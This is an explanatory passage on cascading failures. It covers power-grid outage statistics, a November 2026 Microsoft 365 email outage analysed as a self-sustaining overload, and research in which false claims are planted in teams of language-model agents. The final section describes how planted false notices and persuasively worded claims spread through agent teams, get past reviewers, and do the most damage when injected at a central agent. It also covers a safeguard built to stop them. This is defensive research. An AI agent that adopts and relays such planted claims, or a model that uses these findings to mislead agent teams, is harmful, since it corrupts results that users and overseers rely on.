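However, a single value of r can be badly inaccurate for long cascades. In *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, Dobson and Carreras (2010) analyzed 8,864 failures in 5,227 cascades and found an average r of 0.29. Calculated separately for each generation, r was 0.18 for the first step, then rose to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68 before leveling off at about 0.75.

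The utility recorded 6,254 failures in generation 0 and 31 in generation 10. With r fixed at 0.29, the expected number in generation 10 would be 6,254 × 0.29¹⁰, or 0.03. With the rising values of r, it is 27, close to the actual count. Both versions give an average of about 1.4 failures for each initial one, so someone who checked only the average would miss the error of fixing r.

Operators normally run a grid so that it can survive the loss of any one part, but later failures strike a grid that earlier ones have already weakened, which explains part of the rise. Selection may also contribute, because cascades that reach a fifth generation are more likely to come from stormy or busy days, when r may have been high from the start.

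*Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) extends the method to several kinds of loss at once, including failed lines, isolated substations and unserved demand.

### Following is not the same as causing

Ren and Dobson state that a "parent" failure in their model does not necessarily cause its "child" failures. A storm may bring down two lines ten minutes apart without either affecting the other. The storm is a common cause, but the records still support an arrow between the lines. Zhou and colleagues list bad weather among the sources of the long-range arrows in their graph. In 2003, power did shift between the Ohio lines, but overgrown trees also made several of them vulnerable.

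The distinction matters when an analyst uses the graph to choose upgrades, because strengthening the first line won't protect the second if a storm would have brought down both. The predicted 45 percent reduction may therefore be too high. Zhou and colleagues suggest checking the causes recorded for the critical lines and building separate graphs for good and bad weather.

Some failures also happen close together by chance. Dobson and colleagues tested this by assigning random times to the recorded failures. The average r dropped from 0.28 to 0.08, so most of the clustering in the real data isn't coincidence. They estimate that about 6 percent of the failures after the first in each cascade were independent. The test can't distinguish failures that cause one another from failures with a common cause, because randomizing the times removes the clustering from both.

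### Few large cascades and changing conditions

In the records that Zhou and colleagues used, only about 0.22 percent of cascades lasted ten or more generations, or about 15 in 14 years. Resampling the cascades gave a 95 percent confidence range of about two-thirds to 1.44 times that figure. The uncertainty for individual arrows in the graph can be much larger, and the graph omits any joint failure that never appeared in the records.

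The result also depends on how analysts treat the data. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, used the same utility's records and estimated a 0.5 percent chance that a cascade would last ten or more generations, about twice as high. Dobson counted repeated failures of the same line, which Zhou and colleagues left out, and used a fitted curve in which the share of cascades with k generations falls roughly as 1/k³.

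Dobson then fitted the curve separately for different conditions.

| Condition | Chance that a cascade lasts ten or more generations |
|---|---|
| Storms | 3.7% |
| No storms | 0.4% |
| Peak hours (3 to 8 p.m.) | 1.0% |
| Other hours | 0.4% |
| June to September | 0.6% |
| Other months | 0.3% |

A graph based on the whole period therefore underestimates the danger during a storm and slightly overestimates it at other times. It also treats the grid as unchanged for 14 years, although the utility added and retired lines. Separate graphs for each season or type of weather would fit the conditions better, but each would be based on even fewer large cascades.

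Simulation can provide as many cascades as an analyst wants for a given season or level of demand, but it includes only some of the ways failures spread. Dobson and colleagues compared the utility's records with a simulator called OPA, which represents overloaded lines. OPA matched the records well on long jumps between successive failures but produced too few failures close to the previous one. Dobson and colleagues suggest adding faults in protection equipment and lines that run in parallel.

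## The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 and 13 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations, lost access to their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. Load shifted from the failed parts of the system to those still working, as in a blackout. When engineers restarted the failed servers, waiting traffic brought them down again.

The servers belonged to a networking gateway through which connections reach many Microsoft 365 services. Microsoft runs two gateways with different designs so that a service can switch to one if the other fails. Exchange Online is too large to switch, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

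Microsoft issued a preliminary report on 15 November. The next day Charles Lamanna, an executive vice president, posted a summary, which ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026) reprints. Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) followed on 20 November. It replaces the preliminary report, as 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) points out, so it takes precedence where the accounts differ.

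### The sequence of events

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Microsoft begins installing a software fix on the gateway servers. The fix contains a defect. |
| 12 November, 01:07 | Teams, the chat and meeting service, moves its traffic to Exchange Online's gateway. |
| 16:20 | The outage begins during the North American peak. |
| By about 18:20 | More than 80 percent of the North American gateway servers have stopped responding. |
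| 19:20 | Engineers establish that servers are missing and that total traffic has not grown. |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers begin to reverse the July change. |
| 14:17 | Webmail works normally worldwide. |
| 16:10 | The impact on users ends. |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved. |

In the propagation graph below, LOAD means more traffic on each working gateway server, and LOCK-UP means that servers stop responding.

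```
routing fault --> Teams moved ---+
                                 |
14% of capacity offline ---------+---> LOAD ------> LOCK-UP ---> Exchange ---> users
                                 |     ^  ^         |  |  ^      Online
North American peak -------------+     |  +---------+  |  |

|   rerouting   |  |

+---------------+  |

waiting traffic   |

|
July defect ----------------------------------------------+
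```

Three conditions converge on LOAD, and the July defect joins them at LOCK-UP. Two feedback loops lead from LOCK-UP back to LOAD. The rerouting loop spread the failure, and the waiting-traffic loop slowed the recovery.

Microsoft's engineers at first misread the rerouting loop. Their early public updates blamed "elevated load", according to Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours*. Each working server was handling more traffic than usual, but only because others had failed. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* dates the correction to 6:20 a.m. in eastern Australia, three hours into the outage. Inside a loop, load is both a cause and a consequence of failure, so engineers can't tell where the trouble started from the load per server, but they can by comparing total traffic with the number of working servers.

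### Four conditions at once

The defect caused lock contention, in which many processes wait for a resource that only one can use at a time. The contention was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft had tested the fix mostly on weaker machines and with different traffic, so the tests missed the defect. Every gateway server had the same fix, so the defect was a common cause of failure that spare servers could not protect against.

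A routing problem in the eastern United States made Teams connections time out, and an automatic system moved them to the gateway that also served Exchange Online, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. Microsoft regards such moves as routine.

The accounts differ on why nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was offline. Lamanna attributed it to an unrelated issue from the previous day. The final report attributes it to planned maintenance, and IBTimes UK adds that Microsoft was installing the latest version of the service. The difference matters for a risk estimate because an analyst might expect an unrelated fault to coincide with a Teams move once in many years, while maintenance recurs with every new version.

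Losing 14 percent of the servers raises the load on each remaining server by 1/0.86 − 1, or 16 percent. Microsoft says the gateway had enough spare capacity for this, so the reduction was harmless by itself. In its final report, Microsoft also says that the reduced capacity, the Teams traffic and the North American peak, even together, would have caused no disruption without the defect.

In a fault tree, these four conditions would enter an AND gate, but the evidence that the outage needed all four is uneven. The defect had been in place worldwide for more than three months, through many daily peaks, so the defect and a daily peak weren't enough. The defect, the reduced capacity and the Teams traffic then coincided for hours before the peak with only the isolated server failures that Information Age mentions. But these observations don't show whether the outage needed both the reduced capacity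 and the Teams traffic, or whether one of them would have been enough at peak. Microsoft could find out by replaying the day's traffic on test servers with the defect, leaving out one condition at a time.

### When rerouting sustains itself

A small model with invented numbers shows how conditions that are harmless separately can together cause a collapse. A gateway receives 5,000 requests a second at its daily peak and divides them equally among 100 servers, so each handles 50 a second. Any server could handle 160 without the defect, but the defect makes some lock up much sooner, so the limits of the servers in service are spread evenly between 60 and 160. Teams adds 12 percent to the traffic.

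| Conditions | Requests per second | Servers in service | Load per server | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary peak | 5,000 | 100 | 50.0 | No failures |
| 14 servers offline | 5,000 | 86 | 58.1 | No failures |
| Teams traffic added | 5,600 | 100 | 56.0 | No failures |
| Both, with traffic 20 percent below peak | 4,480 | 86 | 52.1 | No failures |
| Both, at peak | 5,600 | 86 | 65.1 | All servers fail |

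In the last case, the load starts only slightly above the lowest limit. About 5 percent of the 86 servers lock up, which raises the load on the rest to 68.6. That load brings down more servers, which raises the load again. After five rounds, 15 percent have failed, and after ten, 22 percent. In the nineteenth round, the total rises from 55 to 85 percent, and in the twentieth, the rest fail. An operator watching the first ten rounds would see the failures slow down and might expect them to stop.

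Whether they stop depends on how many further failures one failure causes. Suppose n servers are working and each carries a load y. All the servers with limits below y have already failed, so the remaining limits lie evenly between y and 160, with n/(160 − y) servers for each unit of load. One more failure adds about y/n to every other server. The expected number of further failures is therefore

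(y/n) × n/(160 − y) = y/(160 − y).

This is the gateway's reproduction number. It is 0.78 at a load of 70 and reaches 1 at a load of 80, where rerouting becomes self-sustaining.

Rerouting doesn't change the total number of requests, so we can work back from a load of 80 per server to the starting load. At 80, the servers with limits between 60 and 80 have failed, which is a fifth of them. The remaining four-fifths carry all the requests, so the load before any failure was 0.8 × 80, or 64. If the load starts at 63, the cascade stops after a tenth of the servers have failed. If it starts at 65.1, about 3 percent higher, the cascade continues until all of them have failed.

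Without the defect, 35 of the 86 servers could handle all 5,600 requests. The same rerouting would then make the service more reliable, as Microsoft intended.

*Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002), by Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai, made this family of models well known. In their model, traffic takes the shortest route through a network, and a node's load is the number of shortest routes that pass through it. Each node can carry its initial load times 1 + α, where α is a safety margin. When a node fails, traffic shifts to new shortest routes, and any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails too. Motter and Lai found that if loads are very uneven, removing one heavily loaded node can set off a cascade that breaks up most of the network, while removing a random node seldom does.

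Any server in the gateway model can take over from any other, so the total load matters much more than which server fails first. Motter and Lai also gave every node the same α. An operator who didn't know about the defect would do the same in the gateway model, setting α at 2.2 because each server normally carries 50 requests and seems able to handle 160. The real α of the weakest servers is 0.2, so they can take only 20 percent more than their normal load. Reduced capacity and Teams traffic together raise the load by 30 percent, which overloads these servers even though it is far below the 220 percent margin the operator assumed.

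Past incidents wouldn't have revealed the smaller margin either. In an internal memo quoted by IBTimes UK, Lamanna said the gateway component had been through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". A reproduction number estimated from those years would have been based mostly on servers without the defect.

### Why the failure outlasted its trigger

Cloud engineers call a failure metastable if it continues after its trigger has gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues introduced the term to research on large computer systems in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A trigger, such as a burst of traffic, pushes a vulnerable system into overload, and a feedback loop then keeps it there. Bronson and colleagues argue that engineers should treat the loop as the root cause, because many different triggers can start it.

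*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang and colleagues, 2022) examines 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. It divides triggers into those that add load and those that reduce capacity, and Microsoft's gateway had both kinds.

The invented gateway behaves the same way. Suppose that all its servers have failed and traffic has since fallen to 4,480 requests a second. All 86 servers together would handle this easily, but if engineers restart only ten, each receives 448 requests a second and locks up immediately. A group with the same mix of limits survives only if the starting load is no more than 64 requests a second per server, so at least 4,480/64 = 70 servers have to return at the same moment.

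Removing every trigger doesn't help much. With Teams back on its own gateway, off-peak traffic is 4,000 requests a second. Even then, and with the 14 missing servers available, engineers would still have to restart 63 servers at once. Like the nuclear support systems, the gateway can be either working or failed under the same conditions, depending on its history.

Waiting traffic strengthens the second loop. While the servers are down, people reload their mailboxes and programs repeat their requests. Outlook India reports that outside mail servers kept trying to deliver their messages, so each restored gateway server immediately faced a queue. If this doubled the model's demand to 8,960 requests a second, a restart would need 140 servers, 40 more than the gateway has. Without the defect, it would need 56 servers. Fixing the defect makes recovery possible, but engineers still have to restart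 many servers together or block some of the traffic.

Microsoft limited the kinds of traffic that could reach the affected servers and added virtual machines. Lamanna says engineers took large groups of servers out of service, at times more than half of a region, and repaired them before letting traffic return. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) lists five steps for each server: removing it from service, restarting it, installing the repair, restarting it again and returning it to the pool.

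Recovery also took longer because Microsoft's automatic recovery systems weren't designed for a failure this large, and its usual tools for undoing a change couldn't quickly reverse one that was months old. Engineers started to install the repair 15 hours after the outage began, long after the end of the North American peak that had helped to trigger it.

To protect delayed mail, Microsoft extended the period for delivery attempts from 24 to 48 hours. It reports that no business messages were permanently lost. Some messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days did expire.

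### The barrier between regions

Microsoft divides the gateway into thousands of "capacity units" and groups these into regions. Barriers between them, called bulkheads, should have kept the failure local. Lamanna wrote that they didn't stop the cascade because of "a separate issue", and Office Watch noted that the preliminary report did not explain it.

According to IBTimes UK's account of the final report, when North America ran out of working capacity, the traffic management system sent that region's users to other regions, which then became overloaded too. Rerouting therefore spread the overload between regions, just as it had between servers within a region. Separate hardware can keep a broken machine from affecting its neighbors, but it doesn't contain an overload if users can still be rerouted to other regions.

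The figure of 80 percent covers only North America, according to accounts of the final report in IBTimes UK and El Cronista. Lamanna wrote that more than 80 percent of servers were unresponsive directly after a sentence about the whole fleet, so an earlier IBTimes UK article, *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, applied the figure to all of the gateway's servers. The worldwide share can't be calculated from this figure alone. If half the servers were in North America, for instance, the unresponsive ones there would make up at least 40 percent of the worldwide total, and any failures elsewhere would add to that.

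### Services downstream of email

Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive moved to the other gateway and recovered early. Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage, but calendars and presence information, which shows who is available, remained unreliable because they use data from Exchange Online. These services depended on the failed gateway both directly and through Exchange Online, and switching gateways removed only the direct dependence.

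The effects on other organizations were often less obvious. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage affected hundreds of British hospitals, doctors' practices and community health services. Some canceled operations or used paper records, and the outage also disrupted urgent cancer referrals. It affected courts in the Philippines and Singapore too, and a judge in Manchester sent jurors home. In Colorado, a sheriff's office had to ask people to post bond in person because its online payments relied on Outlook notifications. An analyst might easily leave the link between Outlook and bond payments out of a dependency graph, since email doesn't look like part of a payment system.

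OpenAI and Anthropic both offer connectors that let their AI systems use Microsoft 365. OpenAI recorded elevated errors in its connector, and the mail, calendar and search tools in Anthropic's connector returned errors for many requests. The connectors are separate products, but they have a common cause of failure because both depend on Microsoft 365. A company that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost access to its mail through both.

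Anderson Economic Group, a consulting firm, estimated the losses at about 7 billion dollars. As with the shop's late orders, such an estimate should count a canceled operation only once, even if the hospital lost both email and calendars.

### What the planned repairs would change

According to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026), Microsoft plans to make failure zones smaller, partition the gateway's capacity, alter how Teams responds to a failure, and change how it distributes traffic so that failures no longer cascade. IBTimes UK reports that the work also includes faster recovery and load shedding (refusing some requests to protect the rest). Microsoft aims to resolve future incidents within an hour. Some of the work will continue into 2027, and some has no date yet.

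Most of these measures act on the arrows rather than on the July defect, so they could also help against a defect nobody has found yet. Changing how Teams responds to a failure would remove one source of extra load. Load shedding would weaken both loops if it starts early. In the model, the gateway could avoid every failure at peak by refusing 8 percent of requests. Refusing just under 2 percent would limit the damage to a fifth of the servers. Once 80 percent of the servers have failed, the gateway would have to refuse 57 percent of requests to save the rest.

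Partitions make a total collapse less likely but can make local outages more common. Suppose the 100 servers form four separate regions, each with 25 servers and 1,250 requests a second. If one region loses six servers, the other 19 must each handle almost 66 requests a second, which is above the threshold of 64, and the region collapses. In a shared pool, the same loss would raise the load to only 53 per server, and nobody would notice. Microsoft can reduce the risk of local outages by keeping more spare capacity in each region, or by letting regions share load up to a fixed limit.

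### Other outages that month

Windows Central notes that the Microsoft outage coincided with problems at the Federal Aviation Administration that grounded flights in the United States. IBTimes Australia also lists November failures at Amazon's cloud service AWS, the bank Chase and United Airlines. These failures could be a coincidence or have a common cause, or one could have contributed to another.

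Coincidence is more likely than it may seem. Suppose large outages occur independently, at an average of one a month. The chance of four or more in a particular month is 1.9 percent, but the chance of at least one such month in five years is 68 percent. The five-year figure is the relevant one because people notice the unusual month afterwards. The result also depends on which failures count as large, and it is easy to choose a definition that produces a cluster.

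Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools as causes of its own outage. The July defect existed only in the configuration of its gateway servers, so it can't have disabled a bank or an airline directly. But the routing problem that moved Teams was also part of the chain of events. Routing problems can affect several organizations at once, so an investigator looking for a common cause could check whether the other organizations had trouble on the same network routes that night.

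Separate explanations for the outages wouldn't rule out a common cause. Two companies could each report an overload, for example, without knowing that an update from the same supplier had lowered their servers' limits. Different dates wouldn't rule it out either. The July defect was present on servers around the world for months and took effect only when the load was high enough, so a defect shared by several companies could cause outages on different days.

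Comparing the organizations' suppliers, software versions and records of recent changes would provide better evidence. If they shared a suspect component, investigators should check whether similar organizations without it had fewer outages in the same period, because a component that almost everyone uses will turn up in almost every failure even if it caused none. The strongest test would be to try to reproduce each outage with and without the suspect component. If the failures occur only when it is present, they have a common cause. If investigators can reproduce each outage without it, from faults that the organizations don't share, coincidence becomes the better explanation.

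To test whether one outage caused another, investigators would need the order of events to the minute and evidence that the system that failed second depended on the one that failed first. For instance, airlines in several countries lost email during the Microsoft outage, but that would explain grounded flights only if the airlines needed email to operate them.

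## Errors planted in teams of language-model agents

Researchers who study teams of AI agents can plant an error and watch where it goes, whereas engineers have to reconstruct how a failure spread after a blackout or a cloud outage. An agent here is a language model with a role, such as planner or reviewer, and its context is the text it receives before it answers. In the team's propagation graph, an arrow from agent A to agent B means that A's output enters B's context.

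An agent counts as failed once it repeats a false claim or relies on it. An agent that receives the claim may accept, ignore, reword or correct it, so the same arrow can transmit one error and stop another.

### One false claim in six frameworks

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted single false claims in teams built with six frameworks, which are software packages that pass messages between agents. The teams had three layouts. In a chain, agents pass their work to later agents. In a star, a central agent instructs the workers and collects their results. In a mesh, all the agents read one shared conversation.

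To see how far an error would spread without an attacker's help, they put an outdated notice about a data source into one agent's standing instructions at the start. They recorded which agents repeated the notice or relied on it, excluding any that mentioned it only to reject it.

| Framework | Layout | Agents | Average share affected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89% |
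| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 3 | 100% |

In the chains, the error moved one agent at a time. In the stars, it spread to the workers as soon as the central agent adopted it, and in the meshes, it reached every agent within about three messages. A reviewer on the team did not reliably stop it.

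These figures probably overstate how easily ordinary mistakes spread, because agents are supposed to follow their standing instructions. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues planted false claims in a message instead. The teams worked on data analysis, mathematics problems and school science questions, with 60 runs for each combination of framework, task type and wording. A plainly worded claim seldom reached the final result, but it did in 47 percent of MetaGPT's runs on mathematics problems.

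More persuasive wording raised the rate to between 77 and 100 percent in every framework except CrewAI, where it was 32 to 52 percent. The connections between agents were the same for both wordings, but the wording changed how often a claim passed along them. CrewAI and LangGraph both use a star layout, yet persuasive claims almost always got through in LangGraph, so the layout alone would not have predicted the difference between the two.

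### Errors that start at the center

In both star frameworks, an error planted in the central agent affected the whole team. When the error started at a worker, the rate fell to 15.9 percent in CrewAI, about a sixth as high, and 9.7 percent in LangGraph, about a tenth as high. The central agent is both a branch and a convergence, because its errors go straight to every worker and a worker's error has to get past it to reach anyone else.

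But part of the gap may arise because the error often failed to affect even the worker that received it. One affected worker makes up 25 percent of a team of four, so the reported rates imply such failures if they are shares of agents. This could happen in LangGraph, for instance, because a worker acts only when the central agent selects it.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. When they intervened at step 2, the agents had accumulated an average of 1.0 rounds of work containing the error, compared with 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. This measure rises with any delay, so it shows how much work a late correction has to undo, but not whether the correction is less likely to succeed.

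### When an error grows from round to round

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with two numbers. The transmission probability, β, is the chance that an affected agent passes the claim to a given reader in one round. The recovery rate, δ, is the chance that an affected agent drops the claim. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i has adopted it. While the claim is rare, two neighbors seldom transmit it at the same time, so their contributions simply add up:

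next sᵢ = (1 − δ) × sᵢ + β × (sum of sⱼ over every agent j that i reads).

Whether the claim grows depends on the effect of repeating this sum. The connection matrix A has a 1 in row i and column j if agent i reads agent j, and a 0 otherwise. Multiplying a list of numbers, one for each agent, by A replaces each agent's number with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads. For some lists, this multiplies every number by the same factor. These factors are the eigenvalues of A, and the spectral radius, ρ, is the largest of their absolute values. If every agent can reach every other, the factor for any such list of positive numbers is ρ.

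In a two-way star of five agents, suppose the central agent starts with a 2 and each worker with a 1. The central agent reads the four workers, so its new number is their sum, 4. Each worker reads only the central agent, so its new number is 2. Every number has doubled, so ρ is 2. In a fully connected team of five, suppose every agent starts with a 1. Each reads the four others, so every number becomes 4, and ρ is 4.

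One round therefore multiplies such a pattern by 1 − δ + βρ. This is greater than 1, and the claim spreads, if

βρ > δ.

With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, for example, the claim's prevalence falls to 0.9 times its previous value each round in the star but rises to 1.1 times its previous value in the fully connected team. The ratio βρ/δ is the model's reproduction number.

In a one-way chain, by contrast, if the first agent starts with a 1 and the others with 0, each multiplication moves the 1 to the next agent. After five multiplications, only zeros remain. Any other starting values also end at zero, so ρ is 0. The same is true of every DAG, because every route in it ends.

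The condition can therefore never hold in a pipeline without loops, however easily errors pass through it. With β = 0.92, the value that Xie and colleagues estimated for their chain, a claim planted in the first of five agents would reach the last in 72 percent (0.92⁴) of single passes. The condition tests whether loops make an error grow from one round to the next, but a pipeline's user needs to know whether the error reaches the end. That depends on the routes through the pipeline, as in the bridge network.

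### What the fitted values show

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ in a separate experiment with five agents, five rounds and 20 runs per layout. They planted a random codeword instead of a false claim and counted an agent as affected if its output contained the exact codeword. In the table, β, δ and the final share are their figures, and ρ and βρ follow from the layouts.

| Layout | β | δ | ρ | βρ | Final share affected |
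|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Fully connected | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with some return arrows | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0 to 1.73 | 0 to 1.47 | 82% |

In the last layout, each of four possible return arrows had a 30 percent chance of being included. Xie and colleagues made this random selection once for the whole experiment and do not report which arrows were included. There was a 24 percent chance that none were, which would make ρ zero again. If all four were included, ρ would be 1.73.

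The growth condition predicts that the codeword will die out in the one-way chain, but it reached 92 percent of the agents. The paper doesn't discuss this. Its curve for the chain still fits well because Xie and colleagues fitted the full equations, in which a claim can travel down a chain, rather than the growth condition. They later report how far βρ exceeds δ for a star and a mesh, but not for a chain.

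The fitted curves are typically within 3 to 7 percentage points of the observed averages, but each fit adjusts two numbers to match four points. If β described only how susceptible the agents are, it would be similar in every layout, but it ranges from 0.37 to 0.92. It evidently also reflects part of the layout's effect, so an analyst who measured β in a chain couldn't safely use it to predict results in a mesh.

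The experiment was also an easy test of the growth condition, because δ was close to zero and almost any loop then satisfies the condition. A better test would compare teams with βρ slightly below δ to teams with βρ slightly above it.

The equations fit less closely for real false claims, with a typical error of about 17 percentage points. The two star frameworks also need different transmission probabilities, 0.22 for CrewAI and 0.47 for LangGraph. The equations update each agent's probability separately, so the echo error that inflated the attack graph's probabilities can occur here too.

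They also don't explain the full gap between the center and the workers. In a four-agent star, the self-sustaining pattern gives the central agent 1.7 times the weight of a worker, but the measured gap was six- to tenfold. A single β for every arrow can't represent a team in which the workers follow the central agent's instructions but the central agent checks what they send back.

### Checking claims between agents

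Xie and colleagues then built a safeguard that intercepts messages, splits each one into separate claims, and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the safeguard blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the evidence. If the record neither supports nor contradicts a claim, the safeguard's fast mode forwards it with a warning, its balanced mode verifies it if an influential agent sent it, and its strict mode always verifies it.

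The table compares these modes with a self-check by each agent, an existing message filter called AGrail, and a guard that restricts which agent may act next. Tokens are the units of text that a language model processes.

| Safeguard | Result free of the planted claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable, clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
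| Routing guard | 76% | 16% | 13,300 |
| Fast mode | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
| Strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |

AGrail and the routing guard kept the planted claim out of most results, but the team seldom produced a usable result. Counting only infections would not have revealed this problem.

The averages for the new safeguard include plainly worded claims, which seldom spread anyway. For persuasive claims alone, the three modes kept 86, 90 and 93 percent of results clean. The lowest figure for any combination was 58 percent, for the fast mode in LangGraph. The safeguard also checked claims against a knowledge base the researchers had built, so it may do worse on subjects the knowledge base doesn't cover.

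The safeguard depended on the step that blocks or returns a message. When Xie and colleagues removed that step but left the checks running, only 3 percent of results stayed clean, about the same as with no safeguard.

In the LangGraph star, the fast mode lowered the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.07 and the final share of affected agents from 80 to 18 percent. The fitted δ was zero, so βρ still exceeded it. According to the fitted equations, the claim's reach was still growing by about 12 percent per round, down from 65 percent, but the task ended before the claim could spread far. The same equations predict that the claim would eventually reach most agents if the team kept working for many more rounds.

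### Agents that average what they read

In the equations of Xie and colleagues, one successful transmission is enough to give an agent the error, so additional neighbors without the error don't protect the agent. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) found a different response when they planted attitudes instead of facts. They prompted some agents to take an extreme position on one of 56 human values, such as equality or wealth. A language model then scored, from 0 to 10, how strongly the other agents' answers supported that value.

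An agent's score rose roughly in proportion to the average score of the answers it had read. The slope is the agent's susceptibility. Suppose an agent with a susceptibility of 0.5 reads five answers, and one of them shifts by 10 points. The average shifts by 2 points, so the agent's score shifts by 1. If the agent had read only the shifted answer, its score would have shifted by 5. Neighbors without the planted attitude therefore dilute its effect. Liu and colleagues found that a planted shift had less effect when it entered at an agent that also read many others. Averaging also hides which agent held which view, which matters whenever one agent merges several inputs.

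Average susceptibility ranged from 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.61 for Gemma-3-27B, with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen3-8B in between. Susceptibility varied even more between values than between models. In tests with Qwen3-8B, the agents were arranged in layers of five, and each agent read the output of every agent in the previous layer. A shift in the first layer persisted for a value with a susceptibility of 0.98 and soon faded for one with 0.28. Simple multiplication gives the same pattern, with 94 percent of the shift remaining after three more layers in the first case and 2 percent in the second. Both teams are DAGs with a spectral radius of zero, so the growth condition gives the same result for both.

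In a more realistic test, a planner, a drafter and a reviser wrote short opinion pieces. Liu and colleagues planted an attitude only in the planner's instructions. The outlines scored 7.00 out of 7 for that attitude and the final pieces 6.89 or 7.00, compared with 3 or 4 without the planted attitude. The attitude passed through two agents that had received no instruction about it. Because the outlines were already at the top of the scale, the test couldn't have detected any amplification.

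Liu and colleagues have good evidence that individual agents respond in a roughly linear way, but weaker evidence that this response predicts the behavior of a whole team. Across the only six values with results from every layout, susceptibility measured on a fresh set of questions had a correlation of 0.76 with the effect on the team's output. The rank correlation was 0.54, which could easily arise by chance with six values (p = 0.27).

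### Measuring each agent's response

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measure how every agent in a team responds to a planted error. They run each question twice, with and without the error. A separate language model scores how much each agent's input and output changed between the runs, from 0 to 1 for each of four kinds of error. They use these scores to estimate how upstream changes combine in an agent's input and how much of the combined change appears in its output.

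They then multiply these estimates along each route of arrows and add up the routes. Suppose a planner's output changes by 0.6, two solvers each pass on half of that change, and an editor's output changes by 0.4 times the change in each solver's answer. Each route contributes 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the predicted change in the editor's output is 0.24. Adding up routes in the bridge network counted overlaps twice, but here the editor's two weights come from a joint fit to its actual inputs, which accounts for the average overlap.

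If agents work in rounds, the method treats each turn as a separate node, as in the unrolled attack graph. Every run is then a directed acyclic graph with a finite number of routes, so the sum over routes is finite without a growth condition.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with three Qwen models and six workflows on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They compared it with a simpler fit that maps the planted error directly to the final output, leaving out the agents in between.

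| | Agent-by-agent model | Direct fit |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the measured response | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.36 to 0.58 |
| Average error, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.22 to 0.24 | 0.25 to 0.26 |

The agent-by-agent model is much better at ranking conditions by vulnerability, but only slightly better at predicting the size of the change. An analyst could use it to decide which part of a team to fix first, but not to estimate the expected damage. Yu and colleagues fitted it separately for each workflow, so the results show that it can predict how a familiar team handles new questions, but not that it can predict how a new layout behaves. The scoring wasn't fully blind, because the scoring model received a note about the planted error, with instructions not to treat the note as evidence.

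The method did help with repairs. Yu and colleagues disabled some agents, then restored the instructions of only one. When they used the model to choose which one, accuracy rose from about 0.17 to 0.31, close to the intact team's 0.32. This repair required a record of the same team working normally.

The experiments also measured the effect of a common cause. An error in the task material that several agents read lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the same kind of error in one agent's input lowered it by only 2 to 4 points.

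### When agents weaken errors

Feedback loops can spread corrections as well as errors. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, a mesh of Qwen2.5-14B agents fell from 38 to 8 percent accuracy when they all read the same error, while a team that worked through rounds of feedback fell only from 34 to 28 percent. Both layouts let messages return to earlier agents, so loops alone don't explain the difference. The feedback may have helped agents notice the error, but the teams also differed in their roles and connections, and this comparison can't separate those effects.

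Chains of agents can also weaken errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains on questions from ten fields of knowledge, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. Each agent saw the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers scored how much of each answer lacked factual support by comparing it with reference facts and having a language model judge it. In chains of three agents, this score fell 36 percent, from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

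Factual accuracy, however, fell slightly from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents seem to have removed some correct information along with the unsupported claims. An evaluator using only one of these measures would have concluded either that the chain helped or that it did slight harm.

The result doesn't contradict the near-total spread that Xie and colleagues found in their chains. Jamshidi and colleagues measured mistakes that the models had made themselves, which a later agent had no particular reason to keep, while Xie and colleagues wrote their false notice into an agent's instructions.

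### Can a team be both reliable and resistant?

If agents compare answers, more connections can make the team more accurate, but they also give an error more ways to spread. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) calculate when a team can be accurate enough while still limiting the spread of errors.

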